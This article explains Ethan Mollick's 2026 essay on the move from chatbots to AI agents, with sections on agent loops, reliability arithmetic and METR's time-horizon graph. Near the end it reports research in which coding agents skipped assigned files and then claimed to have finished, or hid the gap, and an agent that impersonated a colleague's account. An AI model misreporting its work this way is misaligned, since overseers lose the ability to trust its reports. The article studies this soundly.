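# Ethan Mollick's essay "The Shape of the Thing" and the shift from chatbots to AI agents

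## What the essay argues

*The Shape of the Thing* is an essay on artificial intelligence (AI) by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. He published it on 12 March 2026 in his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*, with the subtitle "Where we are right now, and what likely happens next". His central claim is that the way people work with AI changed in late 2025. Before then, a person guided a chatbot through each step with repeated prompts. Since then, Mollick writes, a person can hand an AI agent hours' worth of work and get usable results in minutes, so the human part of the job becomes management. He also describes how this will affect firms, markets and governments, and what people should do while matters are still unsettled.

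Mollick writes as a management scholar and heavy user of AI, not as an AI engineer. In WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), host Meghna Chakrabarti introduced him as one of *Time* magazine's hundred most important people in AI for 2024 and an adviser to the White House and Fortune 500 companies. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he promises readers "a research-based view on the implications of AI" and says he writes every post himself, asking an AI for comments only after finishing a complete draft.

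The essay revises Mollick's best-known idea. His bestselling book *Co-Intelligence: Living and Working with AI* (2024) presented AI as a partner to work alongside. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (June 2026), he wrote that the book was about a world in which "Humans were at the center, chatbots were your helpers." According to *Co-Intelligence*, Knowledge at Wharton's article on the book, he advises people to use AI for everything to find out what it does well and badly. He also wanted people to stay "in the loop" because this "helps you maintain and sharpen your skills", as quoted in *AI & Relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post about the book. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) recalls that the book described two ways of working: "centaur" work, in which person and AI take separate tasks, and "cyborg" work, in which they blend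 their efforts. He has since added the "conjurer", who assigns work to agents and judges what comes back.

### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text should come next, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. AI companies charge for a model's use by the token, which is why Mollick can state the cost of AI labour at one firm as at least $1,000 a day in tokens for each engineer.

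A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. The person sends a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, the model produces a reply, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. Mollick described a typical use in *The Shape of the Shadow of the Thing* (2023), the essay that his 2026 title echoes. Students in his entrepreneurship class pitched their start-ups to an AI that he had instructed to respond as a venture capitalist, with four positives and four negatives for each pitch. In his survey of the students, 55% rated the feedback very useful and another 35% somewhat useful.

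An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, then plans, uses tools and checks its results over many steps without a human prompt at each one. It may run on the same model as a chatbot, and the difference is largely in the harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, memory and a place to act. In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era* (February 2026), Mollick told readers that they now had to consider models, apps and harnesses when choosing an AI, whereas "using AI" had earlier meant talking to a chatbot.

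### The argument in six steps

Mollick begins by describing the present, in which agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw let people assign work instead of talking it through. He calls this "an era of managing AIs, rather than working with them". He had been developing this idea for months. In a November 2025 passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, Mollick wrote that the era of the chatbot was turning into that of the "digital coworker", and that the human in the loop was changing from someone who fixes AI mistakes to someone who directs AI work. In January 2026, *One Useful Thing* published a post titled "Management as AI superpower". In *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff*, Willison (2026) observed that Mollick's regular AI guide had been all about chat a year earlier and had since turned to agentic systems.

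Mollick attributes the new way of working to "rapid exponential improvement" in what AI can do. He supports this with AI-made pictures and video of otters, a graph by the evaluation group METR, and four tests of expert knowledge, professional work and puzzle-solving. The rising scores document the improvement, but he is inferring that it changed working habits. That explanation is probably incomplete, since an agent needs a harness, the software around the model, as well as a capable model. Mollick made this point himself twice in the same quarter. He subtitled a January post on Claude Code "With the right tools, AI can accomplish impressive things", and he introduced another post on 31 March by remarking that a model may be good enough for a task while its users still lack suitable tools for applying it. Better models were very likely necessary for the shift, but the essay offers no way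 to tell how much they contributed and how much the software did.

Mollick then argues that firms can now rebuild their work around agents. His example is StrongDM, a security software company where a three-person team leaves all writing and testing of code to AI. The example shows that one firm has tried this, but one small team is weak evidence for his forecast that such radical experimentation is "likely necessary" for other firms.

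Mollick's main forecast is what he calls rolling disruption. As AI abilities cross thresholds, new uses open up and people revise their view of the technology, sometimes overnight. Firms that experiment with agents make abrupt announcements about strategy and staff. Policymakers take more interest and come into conflict with AI companies. He illustrates this with events from one week in February 2026, when a research note moved the stock market, the payments company Block announced it would lay off 40% of its staff, and the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

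A threshold can turn steady improvement into a sudden change. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one error spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time, so a gain of nine points per step makes a nearly useless agent fairly dependable. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents also catch and repair some of their errors. Mollick described another kind of jump in an interview with the software company Sana Labs. He said that the frontier of AI ability usually just expands outwards, but that it changed shape suddenly with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and did well at tasks where earlier AI had done badly.

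Mollick also argues that AI companies openly aim at recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. He bases this on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they achieve it, he predicts, AI will improve even faster, "with an uncertain endpoint".

Mollick ends by urging people to act while they can still influence how AI is used. He argues that workplaces, schools and governments have no clear rules or role models for using AI, so every organisation that finds a good way to use it now sets a precedent for the rest. He offers no evidence that early practices tend to stick. Still, the appeal does not depend much on his forecasts, because it would apply to any powerful technology that institutions had not yet learned to use, even one that had stopped improving. Mollick made a similar point in 2023, when he said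 that even if AI development ended that day, it would take most of a decade to work out what the existing models implied. But the appeal's urgency, the idea that the window for shaping AI "may not last long", does depend on rapid progress.

### Mollick's own reservations

Mollick qualifies nearly all of these claims. He notes that METR's graph has critics, that METR itself has pointed out problems with it, and that all of the tests have flaws. He says AI remains "jagged", meaning that it does some hard tasks well and some easy ones badly. In the Sana Labs interview, his usual example of a weakness was long fiction, which AI fills with clichés and characters to whom nothing bad ever happens. He grants that companies are at a very early stage and that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations". He also says that none of the events of the week in February was what it first appeared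 to be.

These concessions narrow the opening claim. If most organisations have barely changed, then only a minority of users and firms has entered the new era, and the essay is better evidence of what agents make possible than of what people generally do now. In his February guide, Mollick wrote more carefully that it had "become practical" to use AI as an agent. The concessions also weaken his illustration of rolling disruption, because the research note was a fictional scenario and Mollick thinks Block used AI as cover for its layoffs. Such events show how investors and managers respond to expectations about AI. Those responses can be disruptive, but they are poor evidence that AI had crossed any threshold of ability that week.

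Mollick accepts that progress may stall, or that organisations may absorb the changes gradually, as they did with earlier technologies that took decades to reshape the economy, but he writes that he "wouldn't bet on it." The only reason he spells out is recursive self-improvement (RSI), so his confidence rests heavily on what AI companies say they intend to do. Those companies know their own work better than any outsider, but they also benefit when customers and investors expect rapid progress. Mollick lists ways the plan could fail: too little computing power or data, the difficulty of AI research, or a limit on what language models can do. He gives no probability for any of them. He also gives no date or size for the disruption he expects, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

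### The 2023 essay behind the title

Mollick published *The Shape of the Shadow of the Thing* in October 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote that nobody could yet see the Thing that the AI companies were building, or even the shadow it would cast over work and education, but that one could get a sense of its general shape. His most definite prediction was that Google's forthcoming model, Gemini, would overtake GPT-4 within weeks, though not by enough to start a new phase of AI. He expected the field to consist of OpenAI, Google and perhaps one or two others. He also expected AI that could see, speak, look things up and draw on a user's own data. Such a system could serve as "personal assistant, intern, and companion". In the hands of companies and governments, it might become a helpful coach or a "troubling panopticon".

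Gemini took longer than Mollick expected and did not clearly beat GPT-4. Google released Gemini's strongest version in February 2024. Willison linked to Mollick's review that day and described the model as competitive with GPT-4. Mollick wrote that there had been one advanced model to study and now there were two. His guess about the field was more accurate. By his count in October 2026, twenty models had held the lead since GPT-4 lost it, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

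Mollick's 2023 forecast of an assistant that sees, speaks and searches was fairly safe because, as he said at the time, all of its parts already existed. He missed the change that the 2026 essay is about. The 2023 piece contains nothing on coding agents or on handing over hours of work to AI. The closest it comes is a small experiment with Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which then ran on GPT-4. Asked for a Nike advertisement in the style of a 1920s poster, Bing looked up the art of the period, wrote its own prompt for an image generator and, on request, criticised the picture and made another. Mollick called this "a cycle of self-improvement", and by 2026 he was using almost the same words for AI that builds its own successors.

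Mollick therefore described existing tools well in 2023 but was weaker on what would come next, which is some reason to give his account of agents more weight than his forecast of rolling disruption. The two essays close with nearly the same appeal. In 2023 he also wrote that human decisions, not machines, would determine the outcome, though he added "at least with our current generations of LLMs" (large language models).

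### How readers received it

By late 2026 the essay had about 1,040 likes on Mollick's newsletter, close to the middle of the range for his posts since March. Some of the first responses were friendly. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, wrote in OLDaily (2026) on the day of publication that he believed Mollick about the recent improvement in AI. He had spent the previous day with Claude, moving his own newsletter to an Amazon email service, which he thought would once have taken a week. The week is one person's estimate, and Downes describes working with the AI and learning a lot as he went, which sounds closer to co-intelligence than to managing an agent. *The Shape of the Thing*, by the design studio Big Medium, takes up the essay's exhortation instead, telling readers that "This is not a time to be passive" and urging them to see a role for themselves and their organisations.

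The most detailed criticism is of the word "exponential". *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an unsigned Substack post from the same month, counts eight uses of the word in the essay and disputes them all. A quantity that grows exponentially keeps doubling at a fixed interval. Logistic growth looks much the same at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Mollick's four tests all have a maximum score of 100%, so no exponential curve can describe them for long. One of his fitted curves doubles every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% in late April. According to the post, Mollick had conceded on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement, but he left that out of the essay.

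The objection is correct about the charts, but its author also treats them as evidence against continuing exponential progress, and they aren't evidence for or against it. Once a model answers nearly every question on a test, its score must flatten, whether or not its abilities keep growing elsewhere. Mollick partly acknowledges this when he writes that the gains show few signs of slowing until they reach the top possible score. The objection doesn't undermine his account of agents, which requires only that models became good enough to finish useful work. His expectation of further and larger shocks is more vulnerable because it depends on continued improvement.

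In 2024, before this essay, Mollick wrote that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. An exchange published by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of such claims, raised the basic question of what it would mean for capabilities to double. A model that is right 85% of the time cannot become right twice as often, so a claim of doubling needs a measure that can double. The only evidence in Mollick's essay that uses such a measure is METR's graph, which expresses ability in hours of human work.

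## Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw: the agents behind the claim of a new era

Mollick dates the new era from the arrival of three agents. Anthropic released a first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. A programmer opens it in a project folder and describes a job, and the agent reads and edits the files and runs commands on the computer. Codex is OpenAI's equivalent. According to Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an OpenAI engineering post, the name covers a program that runs on the user's own machine, a cloud version and an extension for a code editor. OpenAI launched the local program in April 2025.

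OpenClaw began outside the large AI companies. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as open-source software in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, works with models from several companies and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. People use it for tasks like managing email and calendars as well as for coding.

Claude Code and Codex were already more than six months old by the "late 2025" that Mollick's essay refers to. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* he wrote that late 2025 brought "the first real coding agents", which is right only if "real" means able to work unsupervised. Since the products already existed, the change he noticed must have come mainly from improvements in their reliability.

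### How an agent works through a task

Bolin gives the example of a user asking Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness combines this request with standing instructions, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder and the rules on which folders the agent may change. It sends the resulting prompt to the model, which responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool.

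In Bolin's example, the model first produces a short note about the diagram and a request to display the README. The harness runs that command, adds the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can then request an edit. If a command fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model can try something else. For longer jobs, Codex also gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. The loop stops when the model produces a message without requesting a tool, in this case a report that it has added the diagram. Bolin's imaginary user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt.

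This basic loop doesn't guarantee that the diagram is correct. The run ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not it has done the job properly. Any checking has to come from the model, tests it runs or the user.

The harness also has to serve as the model's memory, since a model retains nothing between queries. Codex therefore resends the entire conversation at every step, and the prompt keeps growing. Because each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, OpenAI's servers can reuse most of their earlier computation. But a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and hundreds of tool calls may fill it. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

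Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that shortening the history into a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified", after which the agent relies on a claim that nobody has checked. The harness also partly limits the damage an agent can do. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards.

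The same loop can run for hours. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes using Claude Code to ask Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a map of how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. Fable started other agents to do the research, and they collected more than 2,200 flights, along with train timetables and road speeds. While they worked, Fable wrote the code for the map. It then launched more agents to test the code, and it took notes on its progress throughout. The agents corrected much of the work themselves, but Mollick had to point out that the travel times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates. He asked for real ones, and Fable set groups of agents to research them and test one another's results.

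### Why a small gain in reliability can feel like a leap

The earlier arithmetic for a twenty-step job applies to jobs of any length. If one error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes N steps with probability p^N. It completes 100 steps about 37% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
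|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 1% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8% | about 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | about 693 steps |

The last column calculates the length as ln(0.5) divided by ln(p), a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues. When errors are rare, that is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of job an agent can manage. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single questions. But on a 500-step job, an agent would fail almost every time at 99% and succeed more often than not at 99.9%.

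The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning before answering, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

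Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. They could also carry out far more steps in a single reply. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. For older models, p^N was too high an estimate because one error made the next more likely.

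In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a September 2025 post, Mollick explained the sudden usefulness of agents in much the same way. He wrote that small gains in accuracy greatly increase what an AI can do, and that the newest reasoning models are "actually self-correcting". The second claim goes further than the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which showed that earlier errors no longer made reasoning models perform worse, but not that the models corrected those errors.

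An agent that can fix its own errors has much better odds of finishing a long task. If it errs on one step in a hundred but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, only one step in a thousand causes lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Wang and colleagues model errors that take time to become irreversible. They assume a 3% chance of going wrong at each step and, after that, a 5% chance per step that the mistake becomes irreversible. With no recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. That rises to about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of recovering from a mistake. This agent is more likely to get through 100 steps than the 99% agent in the table, even though it errs three times as often.

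Those figures are illustrations, and real agents often miss their errors. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

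Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, their results cannot show how often agents recover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, though they still struggled where feedback was unclear. That difficulty would help explain why agents became useful first in programming, where tests expose many errors. Programmers can also undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version of a file, which isn't possible with a sent email.

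Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a real task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the risk stays constant, so doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, turning 80% into 64%. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot tell us which view is right. A mixture of hard and easy tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk, because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones. When Zhao asked two open models to do twice as many steps, they became less accurate even on the opening steps shared by the short and long versions. So although the constant-risk formula explains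 why progress can feel sudden, it is a poor guide to whether a particular agent will finish a particular job.

### When the shift happened

Practitioners' dates for the turning point differ by more than a year. StrongDM's software team puts it in October 2024, when Anthropic revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With that revision, the team wrote, long coding runs "began to compound correctness rather than error". Willison (2026) quotes the team in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, but also writes that many developers saw an inflection point in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 seemed to make coding agents much better at following instructions and handling complex work. He had seen working demonstrations at StrongDM in October 2025, before either model came out.

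Mollick announced the change several times. On 11 September 2025, he wrote in *On Working with Wizards* that people were moving "from collaboration to conjuring". GPT-5 Pro had just spent under ten minutes on an academic paper that had taken him more than a year, and found a small error that no reader had noticed. Claude Opus 4.1 had turned a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop, twice fixing errors without being told. On 29 September he wrote that AI had "quietly crossed a threshold", after Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the findings of an economics paper from its data and translated the statistical code into another programming language. His "digital coworker" passage followed in November. By February 2026 he was calling his latest guide to AI tools "a very large break with the past".

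All these dates can be right if agents improved gradually and people were waiting for different levels of ability. By the formula above, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 50-step job once it gets 98.6% of steps right, but a 500-step job requires about 99.86%. Someone with short jobs to hand over will therefore notice the change earlier, and so will a team willing to spend heavily on testing, as StrongDM's was. At the rate Sinha and colleagues cite from METR, a doubling every seven months, the length of feasible tasks would have grown about three and a half times in the thirteen months between October 2024 and November 2025. Differences in the work and in people's patience could easily explain a gap of that size.

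Whether AI seemed ready could also depend on whether a manager needed a passable draft or excellent work. Fortune (2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which AI grew steadily more reliable over the years. By late 2025, models produced work that was usable without edits on roughly 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching the top grade never exceeded 50%.

Mollick came round to a similar view in "The twilight of the chatbots", published in June 2026. He wrote that AI progress follows a curve but seems to come in leaps because "we keep experiencing a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". This fits the evidence better than a new era with a starting date. Many experienced programmers probably began to trust agents with larger jobs in late 2025, but that date rests on their recollections, and their habits may have changed more abruptly than the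 technology did.

### What has ended, and what has not

In the same June post, Mollick says that working with AI as a co-intelligence is "still common and useful", but is becoming less common for valuable work because agents that run for a long time and correct themselves do not need constant human intervention. In the Sana Labs interview, he explained that the back-and-forth assumed AI made many mistakes, needed close watching and could not act in the world. On this account, a person no longer needs to connect every step to the next. He still wanted people in the process, and he called StrongDM's removal of them from coding "the wrong way to go, ultimately".

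Mollick's three ways of working cover both habits. Centaurs and cyborgs share a job with AI, and only conjurers hand over the whole job. In October 2026, he gave the practical reason for adding the conjurer. The older two methods keep a person in the loop, "but you can only be in so many loops at once."

Arnold (2026), in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, applied the scheme to her own work in higher education and sorted six tasks as centaur, five as cyborg and six as conjurer. As a centaur, she reads her research interviews and other qualitative data herself and lets AI suggest possible categories. As a cyborg, she develops a research argument in conversation with AI. As a conjurer, she has AI summarize the week's circulars and update a routine annual paper. One person's list can't show what is typical, but she does use all three methods in the same job. Conjurers may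 not need much of an agent, since most of her conjurer tasks are summaries and drafts that a chatbot could produce. Only one, tracking students through admissions, involves an agent monitoring something over time.

Delegating whole tasks is a separate habit from using agents, and other researchers have found it too. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a study of more than 200 Boston Consulting Group consultants who all did the same strategic task. The study sorted them into cyborgs, centaurs and "self-automators", who are similar to the conjurer but have a less flattering name.

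Mollick's second book on AI, *Co-Existence* (2026), came out on 20 October and aims to explain how to work with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you". The things he says AI still does badly include staying consistent through a long conversation and knowing when to say "I don't know". Both weaknesses are a problem for agents that people leave to work alone for hours.

Mollick wrote every chapter draft of the book himself, partly because he finds AI a poor long-form writer, and used AI models for criticism and fact-checking. For the book's website, he gave Claude Code the text, the cover and a few instructions, then suggested changes to the result. He also had Codex show a page written for AI readers to dozens of models and revise it based on their responses. Although he coined the phrase "the end of co-intelligence", he still relied on co-intelligence where he cared most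 about the result being his own.

### Losing sight of the work

Mark Carrigan, who writes about AI in universities, thinks users are giving up more than the tedious parts of a job. In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, his June 2026 response to Mollick's account of the travel map, he wrote that with the newest models it is "just not possible" for users to keep the kind of "sustained agency" they had with Claude and ChatGPT in 2025. He describes the underlying change as a reduced "burden of articulation", meaning that users no longer have to spell out as much of what they want. That saves effort, but users made many of their decisions by spelling things out, and an agent that needs less instruction makes more of those decisions itself.

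Mollick largely agrees. The map required hundreds of small judgements that he neither understood nor had a chance to influence. He called the result "the ultimate black box". In a passage quoted by Carrigan, Mollick compares himself to a patron who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the outcome: "I no longer steer; I commission." In October he repeated that conjuring brings new risks "as we lose control over what, exactly, the AI is doing".

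Some of this opacity is a choice by the companies that design the tools. A reader who commented on Mollick's September 2025 essay said that Claude Code shows its reasoning and tool calls as it works, and that he often interrupts it when he sees it going wrong. Codex's harness includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. A person can still supervise an agent closely, at least on a short job. Doing so for several hours would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, and Mollick judged the record of his map too long to be worth following. Carrigan's "not possible" overstates the limits of the technology, but it describes fairly well what happens when people give agents the long jobs that agents do best.

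Agents' own reports are an unreliable substitute for watching them work. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed to have completed the review or did not disclose the gap, so a manager who read only the closing message would not know that files had been skipped.

The person who signs off on such work may still have to answer for it. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) discusses the writer Cory Doctorow's example of a radiologist who approves an AI's diagnoses. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist is at fault, so in Doctorow's view the radiologist's real job is to take the blame. Blodgett, who has worked in software for many years, expects programmers to end up in the same position.

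Mollick passes on a procedure suggested by OpenAI's researchers that keeps more of the control with people. An expert gives a task to AI, reviews the result, tries a couple of corrections, and does the work personally if it is still not good enough. The researchers estimated that this would make work 40% faster and 60% cheaper. The procedure depends on a reviewer who can tell good work from bad, and Mollick worries that people lose a chance to develop that judgement each time they hand over a task. In the Sana Labs interview he said that established experts are in "great shape", since they can delegate and assess the results, but that companies will have to tolerate a slower learning process if they want to produce new experts.

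## METR's graph of how long a task AI can do

Mollick calls METR's graph "the most famous evaluation in AI today" and gives it one paragraph of his essay. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, partly to warn of dangerous abilities. Its graph plots the length of task that each leading model can complete against the model's release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

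According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the graph, a 12-hour time horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, not the time an agent spends working. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

### From passes and failures to a number of hours

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, repairing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine, and writing a script to convert data into another format takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool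 for testing trading strategies run at 30 times its original speed. A computer can score every task.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so if one person needed one hour and another needed four, it counts the task as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR used a researcher's estimate instead.

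Each AI agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the results. It gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting the curve for each agent gives two numbers, h and β. The value of β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

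Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a β of 1. On a half-hour task, t/h is 0.25, so the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. On a two-hour task it is 50%, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/5, or 20%.

METR then plots h against release date on a scale where each step up multiplies h by the same amount. In the 2025 paper, the points lay close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

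### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The agent in the example has an 80% horizon of half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap depends on the slope β, because the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). The more gradually success declines with task length, the shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it four times out of five.

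Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is unavoidable. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, as Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks, and someone who has learned which ones an agent can handle should get good results much more than half the time.

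Failures on easy tasks also flatten the curve, which can raise the headline number, the 50% horizon. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

### The reading when the essay appeared

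When Mollick published his essay on 12 March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest estimate, about 12 hours. A week earlier, Cotra (2026) had given the 95% confidence interval for this estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The table compares Opus 4.6 with older models, whose estimates come from METR's January 2026 update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
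|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Only the last row includes a correction that METR made on 3 March after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' readings by up to 20%.

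These readings support Mollick's statement that people can give agents "sometimes hours of human work", but the "sometimes" is important, because in the same results Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability was little more than an hour. Mollick was less careful in June, when he wrote that an AI plan from before the winter of 2025 assumed an AI that could do about two hours of work and made frequent errors, whereas a few months later one could get "sixteen hours or more of work from a single prompt". Both figures look like 50% horizons. If so, the newer systems fail at sixteen-hour tasks half the time, as the older ones did at two-hour tasks.

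The table shows no sudden break in late 2025. The horizon roughly doubled between April and August and rose by about half between August and November. It then more than doubled by February, although the intervals are wide enough that the actual growth may have been smoother. This pattern fits the view that AI abilities grew fairly steadily and passed the point where users found them useful.

### Eight doublings, and how fast

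In October 2026, Mollick summed up the graph as eight doublings between GPT-4 and the end of METR's measurements, from four minutes of work to 17 hours. Doubling four minutes eight times does give about 17 hours (1,024 minutes).

The doubling time depends on the start date. Mollick counts the doublings from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but he also says that AI could do a four-minute task "in 2024". He dates the 17 hours to April 2026, when he handed in the draft of his book. Eight doublings in the 37 months from March 2023 come to one every 4.6 months, while eight in the roughly 27 months from the start of 2024 come to one every 3.4 months. Both start dates are consistent with METR's data, because the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original's. Starting in 2024 leaves out months when the horizon barely changed, which shortens the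 apparent doubling time by about a quarter.

METR's own estimates vary even more. For its January update, METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks and calculated the trend over several periods, all ending with the models of late 2025.

| Period starts | Basis | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | METR | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| March 2023 | Mollick's eight doublings | about 141 days | 6 times |
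| 2023 | METR | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2024 | Mollick's eight doublings | about 104 days | 11 times |
| 2024 | METR | 89 days | 17 times |

A forecast of one year's progress thus differs nearly fivefold between the slowest and the fastest row. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old task set, METR's doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models were the same. Progress speeds up after 2024 on both task sets, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

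The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs almost as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nearly three of Mollick's eight doublings, those between four minutes and half an hour, fall in the range where difficulty barely rises, so by this measure the later doublings represent more progress.

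### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

Mollick's essay mentions criticisms of the graph without explaining them. One is that it relies on too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model fails so few tasks, its limit is hard to estimate, and the confidence interval becomes very wide.

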